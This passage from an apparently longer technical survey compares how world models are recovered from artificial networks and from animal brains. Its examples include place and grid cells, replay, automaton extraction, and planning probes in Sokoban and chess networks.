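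Most of this probably comes from recognising what kind of text came recently. A control network trained on text that jumped between the same eight directions in any order reached 0.41 on the same documents. Learning the ring, which describes how the hidden state changes, seems to account for only the remaining 0.08.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) worked without a known process and searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity forms a triangle or a shape with more corners. If such a shape encodes a belief, a point's position inside it should predict the next word better than any single feature does. Five of 13 candidate groups passed this test in at least one of two conditions, and none of three random groups did. This is weak evidence because there were so few random groups. Even if random groups passed as often as the candidates,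 all three would fail about 23% of the time.

Levinson could test only one of the five groups by steering, because the corners of the other four could not be interpreted reliably enough. That group appeared to separate first-person from third-person text. Its steering score was 0.42, not far above the best random group's 0.36. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and says that confirming them would require natural text whose hidden state can be labeled reliably.

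## Recovering maps and predictions from brain recordings

Neuroscientists studying rats have the same difficulty Levinson had with ordinary text, because nobody can write down the beliefs a rat ought to have. They also record only a small fraction of the rat's neurons. But they can track its position and heading, and compare both with its brain activity. The world model in these comparisons is a state representation. Recordings from rats about to set off, and from monkeys following a hidden ball, also provide evidence about prediction.

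### Decoding position from spikes

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called *spikes*. A place cell spikes at one location, while a *grid cell* in the entorhinal cortex, near the hippocampus, spikes at many locations that form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. A *head-direction cell* spikes when the animal faces a particular direction, wherever it is.

To decode position from such cells, an investigator first records them while the rat explores, and works out each cell's average firing rate at each place, fᵢ(x). Later she counts the spikes nᵢ from each cell in a short window of length τ. Bayes' rule then tells her how probable each place is:

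P(x | n) ∝ P(x) ∏ᵢ [τfᵢ(x)]^(nᵢ) e^(−τfᵢ(x))

P(x) is the *prior*, the probability she gave each place before seeing the spikes. The formula assumes that the cells fire independently of one another at any given place, and that their spikes come at random times.

Suppose a corridor has three places and she records two cells. In one window, cell 1 fires three times and cell 2 fires once.

| Place | Expected spikes, cell 1 | Expected spikes, cell 2 | Chance of these spikes | Probability of the place |
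|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 4 | 0.5 | 0.059 | 54% |
| Middle | 2 | 2 | 0.049 | 45% |
| Right end | 0.5 | 4 | 0.001 | 1% |

These figures are based on equal prior probabilities for the three places. If the rat spends half its time in the middle and a quarter at each end, and the investigator uses those proportions as her prior, the middle becomes the best guess, with a probability of 62%.

The prior matters most when the decoded position differs from the rat's actual position, because the rat's location can't then be used to check the result. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, used a uniform prior and decoded each time window independently of the previous one, so when the decoded positions formed a path across the arena, the prior could not have produced it.

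A decoder can also show whether a map stays the same when something else changes. In *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026) recorded about 207 hippocampal neurons at a time while rats ran along a straight track with ten water wells. One of the rewarded wells changed between blocks of trials. Decoders fitted to each block separately estimated the rat's position with an average error of 12.7 cm, and a single decoder fitted to all the blocks had an error of 12.6 cm, so the map evidently did not move with the goal.

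The goal did affect the neurons' activity, but along a direction nearly perpendicular to those that encoded position. That direction accounted for 4.9% of the variation in activity, compared with 40.1% for the two main position directions. Transformers trained on several independent processes separate their beliefs about each process in much the same way.

### A ring found without labels

A decoder fitted to positions can only output positions, even when the cells encode something else. Another approach uses only the neural activity. The firing rates of 22 neurons at any moment can be treated as one point in a 22-dimensional space. If the neurons encode only the animal's heading, the points collected over half an hour should lie on a closed loop, because a full turn returns the heading, and therefore the firing rates, to their starting values.

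The loop may be too crumpled to see. *Persistent homology* detects it by growing balls around all the points and tracking the holes that form between them. Take twelve points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. At a ball radius of 0.26, neighbouring balls touch and enclose a hole, which fills in when the radius reaches 1. A chance gap between four points at the corners of a square with sides of 0.3 appears at 0.15 and fills in by about 0.21. The investigator draws each hole as a bar from the radius where it appears to the radius where it fills in, and treats the long bars as real features of the data.

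In 2019, researchers applied this method to recordings from mice foraging in an open arena. The recordings came from a part of the thalamus that contains head-direction cells, and the analysis found one long-lived loop and no sign of a more complicated shape. The researchers fitted a curve to the loop, marked equal distances along it, and used the mark nearest to the activity at each moment as their estimate of the mouse's heading. They had to choose a zero point and a direction of rotation, because the activity alone doesn't determine them. With those chosen, the estimates closely matched the measured heading.

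In one mouse, 22 cells from a brain area of several thousand were enough to recover the loop. Position on the loop accounted for about 94% of the variation those cells shared, compared with about 75% for the measured heading. The difference may have arisen because the loop followed the mouse's own sense of direction, which can be wrong, or because the measurements were slightly off.

The researchers found that during REM sleep, when the mouse gets no information about direction from the world, the activity stayed on essentially the same loop and drifted along it. The brain must therefore maintain the loop itself. The waking data left open whether the loop came from the senses, because the view goes round in a circle as the mouse turns, so neurons that responded directly to the view would trace a loop too. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* describes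 a similar drifting "virtual" heading in another head-direction area.

Activity that strayed from the loop also tended to return to it. Theorists had predicted this for a *continuous attractor*, a circuit whose connections let it settle into any of a continuous range of stable patterns. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) argues that we can now rigorously claim that the brain constructs and uses such circuits. The mouse recordings are better evidence that the brain constructs them than that it uses them, and they don't show whether the thalamus maintains the loop alone or with help from other areas.

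During non-REM sleep the loop became a cone, with distance from the tip reflecting the neurons' overall firing rate. Decoders trained on waking activity had found mostly rapid, random drift in this stage, because their fixed labels matched every pattern to some point on the waking loop and hid much of the structure. When the researchers analysed the whole cone, they also found sustained sweeps in one direction at about eight times the speed of waking movements.

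### A torus in grid cells

Grid cells should produce a different shape, a *torus*, which is the surface of a ring doughnut. They come in *modules*, groups of cells whose hexagonal firing patterns have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. If a rat walks one full spacing along either of two grid directions 60° apart, every cell in the module returns to the same activity. The module's activity therefore repeats across the floor in identical tiles, and each tile works like the screen of an old video game, where a character who walks off one edge reappears at the opposite one. Joining both pairs of opposite edges makes the torus. *Hexagons all the way down* works through this geometry and shows that the activity of only one or two cells leaves the position within a tile ambiguous.

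In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded 7,671 neurons from three rats with silicon probes and identified six modules, each with between 66 and 189 grid cells. A torus should give four long bars: one because the points form one connected piece, two for the two directions around the torus, and one for the hollow inside it. All six modules had these bars while the rats foraged in an open arena. As a control, they shifted each cell's spikes in time, which keeps the cell's own rhythm but breaks its relation to the other cells. None of 1,000 such shuffles gave bars as long.

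Some of this follows from the hexagonal pattern, because if a module's cells all fire in patterns that repeat with the same spacing, their average rates must form a torus, whatever circuit produces them. Sleep is therefore again the better test. With the rats resting in an opaque box, the torus appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. The cells also kept similar positions on the torus. A cell's preferred spot in sleep was typically about 30° from its waking spot, compared with about 136° in shuffled data.

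The failures show how much the result depends on which cells the probe records. One module with 72 cells showed no torus in either kind of sleep, and Gardner and colleagues suspect that this was too few. Another module, with 111 cells, showed no torus in slow-wave sleep until they analysed only the 69 cells that fired in bursts. A missing torus is therefore weak evidence that the brain has no map.

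A 2024 study, *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, found the torus in mice whose heads were held still while they ran on a wheel. Since the mice could only run forwards or backwards, the second dimension can't have come from their movements. The torus stayed the same from session to session, but its alignment with the virtual track changed when the experimenters altered the visual contrast or how far the scene moved with each step, and sometimes even when they changed nothing.

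Inferring the circuit from the shape is harder. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) conclude from real data and a simple model that rhythmic brain activity plays a key part in making the torus appear, so the torus does not simply reflect where each cell fires. In the simulations in *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, networks with differently shaped attractors produced grid patterns of similar regularity and spacing. Gardner and colleagues argue that only attractor models predict a torus that persists during sleep, but accept that other mechanisms may also operate.

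### Paths the rat has not yet taken

A predictive world model should be able to represent places where the animal isn't. Pfeiffer and Foster looked for this in four rats, recording up to 250 hippocampal neurons at once in an arena two metres square with 36 wells. The rats had to find chocolate milk at a random well, then return for more at a "home" well that stayed the same all day. For the first 19 trials of each day, the random wells never repeated, so each trip home started from a new place.

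When the rats paused, many neurons sometimes fired together in a burst. Pfeiffer and Foster decoded these bursts and found 2,028 that traced a path across the arena. The paths were between 40 cm and two metres long, but the bursts lasted only about a tenth of a second on average. Such activity is called *replay*, although the animal has never taken some of the paths.

Bursts that began away from home ended at the home well more often than at any other well. The decoded paths matched the route the rat was about to take much more closely than the one it had just taken, even in the first 19 trials. They also matched the upcoming route when the rat was about to go somewhere other than home. The rats faced the way they would go no more often than chance, which rules out the possibility that the neurons were simply encoding whatever lay in front of the rat.

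These results suggest planning, but a decision made elsewhere in the brain might cause both the burst and the run. The open floor also makes the task easy, because every straight line is a possible route, and Pfeiffer and Foster didn't know whether replay could produce routes around barriers. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* later reanalysed recordings from a maze whose layout changed between sessions. It reports that the rats' replays resembled the imagined runs of an artificial agent that had learned to pause and plan.

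Other experiments fit less well with the idea that replay is used for planning. *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* studied four rats that had to choose between a safe arm of a maze and one where they got a shock. Nearly all the replays occurred at the reward site, while the rats waited between trials, and they favoured neither the safe arm nor the dangerous one. At the point of choice, one rat replayed the path up a shock arm twice and then took the safe arm.

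This rat could have been considering the bad option before rejecting it, which would fit the planning theory. But if replays of the chosen path and the rejected path both count as planning, the content of a replay can't test the theory. Many other studies have also found replays, after a reward, of the places that led up to it. These look more like remembering.

The timing of replay may be more informative. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful. After learning the outcome, they replayed paths they had recently visited less often, perhaps to avoid forgetting them. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) also found support for replay's use in both planning and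 preserving memories, so there seems to be little reason to insist on only one.

Golipour and colleagues have the best recent evidence about where the goal comes from. In the three seconds before a run, the decoded sequences shifted toward the new middle goal when the goal changed and shifted back when the old one returned, although the rat sat in the same spot each time. Silencing the nucleus reuniens, a part of the thalamus that links the prefrontal cortex to the hippocampus, weakened the bias toward the goal but left the coding of position intact. The map and the choice of where to look ahead on it therefore depend on partly separate circuits.

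### A ball behind a screen

Hiding a moving object tests prediction more directly, because the brain has to keep updating its world model without seeing the object. In *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* (Rajalingham, Sohn and Jazayeri, 2025), two monkeys played a version of the computer game Pong. A ball crossed the screen, sometimes bouncing off the top or bottom, and after 0.6 to 1.9 seconds went behind a large rectangle for a similar length of time. The monkeys had to move a paddle to where the ball would come out.

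The researchers recorded 1,889 neurons in the frontal cortex over 79 different trajectories. They trained a single linear decoder, much like the probes used on Othello-GPT, to estimate the ball's position throughout the trial. Its estimates correlated with the true position at 0.97 horizontally and 0.83 vertically, and it did no worse when the ball was hidden.

The vertical figure is more impressive than the horizontal one. The ball always moved right at a steady speed, so a neuron that tracked only elapsed time would largely predict the ball's horizontal position.

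The monkeys' movements are a bigger problem. They could look wherever they liked, and their eyes tended to stay near the hidden ball, so neurons that controlled the eyes would also seem to track the ball. The correlation stayed above 0.6 after the researchers adjusted statistically for the eye and hand movements they had measured. This adjustment can't remove the influence of unmeasured movements, and the researchers suggest repeating the experiment with the monkeys' gaze fixed.

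They also compared the neurons with 192 recurrent networks that they had trained on the game before making any recordings. Some networks were trained only to intercept the ball, and they did so without tracking it behind the rectangle, so playing well was not evidence of simulation. Others also had to report the hidden ball's position. How well a linear readout could recover that position from a network's activity accounted for 52% of the variation in how closely the activity resembled the monkeys', while the network's skill at the game accounted for 24%.

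About a quarter of a second after the ball started moving, the researchers could already decode its endpoint from the monkeys' brain activity, unlike in any of the networks. Errors in this early signal correlated with the monkeys' own errors. The monkeys may have made a quick guess and then refined it by following the ball in their heads. The same decoder worked whether or not the ball bounced, which suggests the monkeys weren't just using the endpoint and the time elapsed to fill in positions along a straight line, since that would fail for bounces.

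These recordings have a limitation that recordings from an artificial network wouldn't. The neurons came from dozens of sessions, and the researchers averaged each neuron's activity over repeats of the same trajectory before combining them. The result describes the monkey's typical estimate of the hidden ball's course, but it can't show whether that estimate was also wrong on trials where the monkey missed.

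### Changing the map

None of these recordings shows that the animal uses the information investigators decode from them. To show that, investigators have to intervene, as researchers did when they edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

Fruit flies are convenient for this because their compass neurons form a physical ring in the brain. A microscope shows a patch of activity moving around the ring as the fly turns. The 2026 review *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* notes that the patch may lag, jump or become unstable when the scene turns at a different rate from the fly.

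Experimenters can also move the patch by genetically modifying the neurons to respond to light and shining light on another part of the ring. The old patch disappears as the new one forms, so the circuit apparently represents only one heading at a time. This is good evidence for an attractor. To show that the fly steers by its compass, experimenters also have to see the fly change course to match the patch's new position.

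In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) tested whether activating place cells changes the behaviour of mice. The mice ran along a two-metre virtual track and had to stop and lick in a reward zone to get sugar water. The researchers found the place cells for that zone, then used light to activate them when the mouse was only halfway there. On average, about 15 of the cells responded. The mice licked more in the middle of the track, as they normally would in the reward zone.

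When the researchers activated cells for the start of the track instead, the mice more often ran past the reward zone. Activating a larger number of neurons that weren't place cells had no such effect on licking, so general excitement isn't a good explanation.

The label "place cell" is less secure, because a cell that fires in the reward zone might instead encode the expected reward or the urge to lick. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, found that place cells' firing also depends on the rat's direction relative to points clustered near its goal, and that these points moved when the goal did. The start-of-track result gives some support to the place interpretation. Those cells had nothing to do with licking, and the mice overshot after the light had gone off, as expected if they thought they were further back than they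 were.

| | Editing Othello-GPT | Stimulating place cells in mice |
|---|---|---|
| What the experimenter sees | Every activation | About 605 neurons per session |
| What she changes | Exact values, in any direction | Extra activity in about 15 neurons |
| What else changes directly | Nothing | Probably some neurons outside the imaged layer |
| What counts as success | The legal moves for the edited board | More licking, or running past the reward |
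| What remains afterwards | Nothing | Shifted place cells and less licking at the reward |

Fifteen neurons seems very few, given that Othello-GPT could undo an edit to a single layer. The mouse's brain may have strengthened the edit rather than undoing it, because activating place cells suppressed other place cells, including some that encoded the mouse's real position.

The last row of the table shows a more serious difference. The mice were learning about the stimulation while the researchers were using it to test what the mice had already learned, which a network with frozen weights can't do. Over successive trials, the mice began to slow down before they reached the point where the light came on.

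Even a successful intervention doesn't show that the animal needs the map. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to a familiar goal without a functioning hippocampus. The same caution applies to the edits of Othello-GPT's board representation.

### What complete access changes

Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network, so they don't have to ask whether 72 grid cells are too few. They also don't need to treat dozens of sessions as a single recording, because they can run the network on the same input as often as they like and get the same activations. They can repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the network, which is the control that exposed the weak probes in Rayworld. Neuroscientists have no untrained copy of an adult rat, and their partial substitutes, shuffled spikes and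 sleep, don't show what the same brain would have looked like without the experience.

Correlated behaviour is also easier to handle in artificial networks than in brains. A network that predicts Othello moves makes no eye movements that could track the disc. If two variables are correlated in its training data, as colour and position were in the version of the game without flipping, an investigator can change the data and train another network.

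But complete access to a system doesn't by itself explain it. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone was not enough to explain how the worm behaves. The paper recommends asking separately what a system computes, by what procedure, and with what parts. According to the paper, most work on artificial networks has concentrated on the parts.

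Labels remain a problem for both fields. Many neurons respond to several things at once, as do many units in artificial networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025) describes a method, published in March 2025, that uses a relative of the sparse autoencoder to separate these signals in single neurons and on single trials. The method split the responses of dopamine neurons into one part that reflects how valuable an event is and another that reflects how much it stands out. Ba adds that a person usually still has to name the components, and asks whether they are the true ones. The same question applies to features found in language models, even though researchers can record every activation.

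## Recovering the rule by which the internal state changes

A probe can recover an Othello board and a decoder can recover a rat's position, but neither gives the rule that leads from one board or position to the next. To find it, an investigator looks for a function f inside the system for which

next state = f(present state, action)

The world model here is mostly predictive, and f is the system's own version of the transition function. Richens and colleagues recovered such a function from an agent's choices alone, but most of the methods below also use activations or weights.

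### From hidden states to an automaton

A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, its *hidden state*. If the world it tracks has only a few states, the rule for how they change fits in a small table called a *finite automaton*, which gives the next state for each pair of current state and symbol.

Suppose a network accepts strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s, and its hidden state is a single number. With invented values, it might look like this:

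| String so far | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.88 |
| 11 | 0.07 |
| 110 | 0.10 |
| 111 | 0.95 |

The values form two clusters. A 0 leaves the network in the same cluster, and a 1 moves it to the other. These clusters and transitions make up the whole automaton, which the investigator found without labelling any string "even" or "odd".

Real hidden states contain hundreds of numbers, and with this approach the researcher has to divide the space of hidden states into regions before she knows which automaton she is looking for. A method from 1996 cut each dimension into equal intervals. Even with two intervals per dimension, 50 hidden numbers give 2⁵⁰ regions, about a million billion. Other researchers used clustering algorithms, often with the number of clusters fixed in advance. Too many clusters do little harm because the researcher can merge duplicates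 afterwards, but with too few, strings that need different continuations end up in the same state and the automaton is wrong.

### Learning by queries and counterexamples

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used the L* algorithm instead of choosing the division in advance. L*, published by Dana Angluin in 1987, learns an automaton by querying a teacher, in this case the trained network. In a *membership query*, the algorithm submits a string and the teacher accepts or rejects it. In an *equivalence query*, the algorithm proposes an automaton and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or returns a string on which it fails.

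For the even-ones network, L* first queries the empty string, which the network accepts. It then queries 0, which the network accepts, and 1, which the network rejects, so 1 must lead to a new state. Next it queries 10, which the network rejects like 1, and 11, which the network accepts like the empty string. Both states now have a successor for each symbol, so five membership queries are enough to propose the two-state automaton.

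The first automaton L* proposes is often too simple. If the network accepted only strings whose number of 1s was a multiple of four, it would reject both 1 and 11, and L* would at first treat them as one state. The proposed automaton would then wrongly reject 1111, which the network accepts. Adding 11 to the end of each string shows that they belong to different states, because the network rejects 111 but accepts 1111. The compression and distinction tests for sequence models compare continuations in the same way.

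Equivalence queries are hard to answer because nobody can check infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues built a second, rougher automaton by dividing the space of hidden states into regions, starting with just one. When the two automata classified a string differently, the researchers ran it through the network. If the L* automaton was wrong, the string became a counterexample. If the second automaton was wrong, they split one of its regions. The search ends when the two automata classify every string the same way, but this doesn't prove that the network does too.

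The method recovered the right automaton in under two seconds for each of seven standard small languages, including one that requires even numbers of both 0s and 1s. For networks trained on random ten-state automata, the extracted automata matched the networks on about 99.9% of 1,000-symbol strings. The interval method did not finish within 1,000 seconds on the same networks, and often produced more than 60,000 states.

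### Why it breaks down

L* takes longer as the number of states grows, and it has no tolerance for noise, so every quirk of the network can add states. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on its training and test sets. Within seconds, the method found that the network also wrongly accepted "25.net". L* kept adding states to fit such mistakes, and its last proposal had 134 states but did little better than chance on the training set. The method did succeed at finding bugs, since random sampling found no such errors in 400 seconds.

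Some worlds can't be represented by a finite automaton. For example, to check whether brackets balance, a network has to count open brackets without any upper limit. On that task, L* added one level of nesting to its automaton after each counterexample and reached eight levels within the time limit.

L* becomes impractical when a world has many independent parts, even if the network models that world perfectly. An automaton for 20 light switches needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, although 20 two-state tables describe the switches completely. A flat list of states cannot express that flipping one switch leaves the others unchanged.

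*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies L* to transformers. Membership queries work as before, but a transformer doesn't pass a single hidden state from one symbol to the next, so it is less clear which activations to divide into regions.

### Combining actions before applying them

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) treats state tracking as a *word problem*, which means finding the single action equivalent to a sequence of actions. For the even-ones network, that action is either "flip" or "leave alone". In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to give the order of three or five objects after each shuffle in a sequence of 100.

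A transformer has too few layers to track 100 shuffles by updating the order one shuffle at a time, just as it has too few to update an Othello board one move at a time. But shuffles can be combined without knowing the starting order, so one layer can merge neighbouring pairs, the next can merge those pairs into fours, and so on. This way, seven layers are enough for 128 shuffles.

To find out which procedure the models had learned, the researchers took two sequences that differed only in the first shuffle. They ran a model on one sequence and, at a single layer, replaced its activations at every position up to some point with those from the other. If the first shuffle's effect moves one position further with each layer, the number of positions they have to replace to change the answer also grows by one per layer. If the model merges shuffles, that number roughly doubles with each layer.

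They found doubling and no sign of step-by-step simulation. Some models also used a shortcut first. Every shuffle is a combination of two-object swaps, and knowing whether the number of swaps is even or odd rules out half of the possible orders. These models computed whether the number was even or odd in their early layers, much as the even-ones network would, and then worked out the rest by merging. Models without the shortcut generally handled longer sequences better. The order of the training data alone could determine which kind a model became.

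An investigator who looked only for successive orders of the objects would therefore miss the rule, because the middle layers hold the combined effect of a sequence of actions. This is closer to a predictive model than to a running record of the state. Li, Guo and Andreas point out, though, that other procedures might also produce the doubling pattern, so it isn't proof.

### When the network writes its states down

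Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained a transformer to write out every intermediate state, as language models do when they reason in text. The model then only has to compute one step at a time, using the last written state and the next action to produce the new state. Their tasks had 60 states and 60 actions, so there were 3,600 possible steps, 60 of them leading to each state.

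The rule was mostly in neurons near the output. A typical neuron responded to the steps that led to one state and pushed the output towards that state. The researchers could assign 90% of the last layer's neurons to a state this way, though only 15.5% of the neurons fitted without error.

This is close to a lookup table with 3,600 entries. An automaton is also a table, so storing single steps this way is hardly a flaw, but the network must also be able to apply the table to new sequences. Zhang and colleagues trained it on sequences that each used actions from only one subset, then tested it on sequences that mixed the subsets. Its accuracy was still perfect, while an LSTM that had done well on ordinary sequences failed. A transformer that had only learned patterns in the actions should have failed as well.

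They also put false states into the written record. A false state further back had almost no effect on accuracy, but a false latest state reduced it to 1.7%. They treat this sensitivity as a weakness, and raised the figure to 89.6% by training on corrupted records. But it is also roughly what we should expect from a network that computes each state from the one before. The evidence that the network does this would be stronger if its wrong answers were the correct successors of the false states.

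The network also failed on long sequences. It was trained on sequences of up to 20 actions and got 99% right at that length, but only 8.8% at 25 actions and none at 30. A transition table works for sequences of any length, so the problem is probably in how the network finds the next action to apply.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

In both of these experiments, the correct states were the training target, so it isn't surprising that the networks represented them. Agents trained only by reward aren't given the correct states as targets.

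In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in simulated houses. The agents sensed only their own movement, so they could discover a wall only by failing to move forward. They still reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never visited, often by following walls. Their path efficiency, which compares the route with the shortest possible one and counts failures as zero, was 62.9%.

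The researchers then copied an agent's memory at the end of a trip into a second agent, which made the same trip. The second agent's efficiency was 85.0%, and it usually skipped the first agent's detours. Second agents with an empty memory scored about 13 points lower, so the copied memory accounted for only part of the improvement. Memory from an untrained network that had been led along the same route was no better than an empty one. The copied memory helped just as much on the return trip, which a stored list of turns would not easily explain.

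A separate network could also draw a rough floor plan from the memory. The drawn plan's overlap with the true plan (the area they shared divided by the area covered by at least one of them) averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for plans drawn from an untrained agent's memory.

This map represents state, but it contains much of what the agent would need to predict what its moves will do, since the position of a wall determines which moves will fail. The experiments don't show that the agent makes such predictions before it moves. Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing floor plans in agents with a depth camera. Brooks might have expected this, because an agent that can see the walls doesn't need to remember them as much.

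### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network that had learned the game from reward, without a built-in model. The network runs its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a *tick*.

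Linear probes were trained to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square, but did far better than probes that received the raw board. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps.

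To watch a plan form, the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The decoded plan became steadily more accurate over those ticks. In individual levels, routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Sometimes the network began planning a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

They then edited the plan in levels with a short route and a long one. Along the short route, they added the probe's "never" direction to the activations, and at the start of the long route they added the direction of its first move. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route:

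| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Same, random directions | Box's route | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions worked surprisingly often, though some worked far better than others. The box's route in layer 3 is the cleanest result.

These edits change the plan, but they don't show how the network works out where a push will send a box. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found part of that rule in the weights of a similar network. That network has separate channels for different directions, each with one number per square. A high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. The weights that update this channel spread high numbers to the next square on the right, where the pushed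 box would end up.

Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 7, so the agent has to push it right from each of squares 1 to 6. In a simplified version of the process, the "right" channel first becomes active on squares 1 and 6, then on 1, 2, 5 and 6, and then on all six. A wall in the way produces negative activity, which the same weights carry back along the route until the route disappears. The network tends to settle on shorter routes because they connect first. The channels don't appear to represent route length, although each step reduces the agent's reward.

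The researchers also edited the weights. When they removed the connections through which the "down" and "right" channels suppress each other, two competing routes stayed active together. When they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40×40 level, although it had been trained only on 10×10 boards. These edits change the rule by which a plan develops, and the Othello experiments included no equivalent edits.

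Editing the agent-movement channels directly also worked better than editing along probe directions, redirecting the agent in 53.2% of cases compared with 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

### Looking ahead in chess

The chess engine Leela normally uses an external search program, but Jenner and colleagues studied its network alone, which processes each position once, with no extra ticks. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. For each puzzle, they looked in the network for signs of the player's second move, the one after the opponent's reply.

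"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" reports the effect of replacing the network's activations on one square with those from a slightly altered board. At layer 10, doing this on the square where the second move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most sensitive other square had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%. A probe identified the second move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

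The closest thing to a transition rule was a set of attention heads, the components that carry information between squares. Some link squares a knight's move apart, and others link squares a bishop's or rook's move apart. Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the piece making the second move from carrying information out of that move's destination square. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, the odds of the right first move fell at least as much as they do when its probability drops from 50% to 18%. They followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they can't say whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) identified further heads involved in look-ahead.

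The network can look ahead and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move it would have played if it had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, stopping at some layer would have produced the winning move, but the full network played a different one. Signs of look-ahead remained in these puzzles, and a probe could read the second move with up to 79% accuracy. The later layers favoured safe play, while most of these puzzles required a sacrifice. Pushing the activations against that preference recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions, so judging the network by its moves alone would have meant underestimating it.

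### Training that makes the rule easier to find

Some kinds of training, such as writing out intermediate states, make the rule easier to recover. Li, Guo and Andreas also influenced which procedure their models learned. Models first trained to predict whether the number of swaps was even or odd later used the shortcut, while models trained from scratch on artificial documents with recurring topics did not.

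*Next-latent prediction* trains the rule as a separate part. As well as predicting the next token, the network has to predict its own next activations. A small function g receives the present activations h and the next token x, and training reduces the error

‖g(hₜ, xₜ₊₁) − hₜ₊₁‖²

If the error reaches zero, g is the rule, and an investigator can run it forwards without the rest of the network. The network computes the chances of the next token from h, and g then gives the next h for each possible token, so h determines the chances of every continuation. Two histories that differ in the chances of some continuation must therefore have different activations, even if their next-token predictions are the same.

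But the formula doesn't make the network merge histories that share a state. A network that stored every token so far would have no error, because g would only need to add the latest token to the list. To get a compact rule, researchers have to limit the size of h and g.

### Separating simulation from memorised responses

Wijmans and colleagues trained one of their agents in a single house with fixed coordinates, and it memorised that house, reaching every goal there but none in other houses. An agent that succeeds in new places can't be relying on memorised routes, but it may still be using rules of thumb such as following walls.

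Another test is to give the network extra time, because a stored answer shouldn't improve with waiting. The Sokoban network's solve rate rose by 4.7% when it received the first board ten times before acting. That fits simulation, but a network that repeatedly applies rules of thumb might also improve with time.

Changing the rule would be a more decisive test. An investigator could alter the Sokoban network's weights so that the "right" channel spread two squares at a time instead of one. If the network plans with that rule, it should plan as if boxes slid two squares in every level, including new ones. If it relies on stored responses to particular boards, there would be no shared rule to alter, so the edit should disrupt those responses without producing a consistent new pattern.

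A researcher who recovers a rule should test it over more than one step. Beckmann and colleagues tested individual moves to recover a street network from a transformer trained on taxi rides, but small errors add up over a long route. If a recovered rule is right on 99% of steps, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it has about a 61% chance of still giving the correct state after 50 steps.

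## A transformer trained on Manhattan taxi rides, tested from outside and inside

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues concluded from a transformer's outputs that it was very far from having learned the street map of Manhattan. In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the same network and found a detailed and mostly correct map. The world model in dispute consists of a state representation (the taxi's current intersection) and a predictive part (the intersection each turn leads to).

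### Learning a city from compass directions

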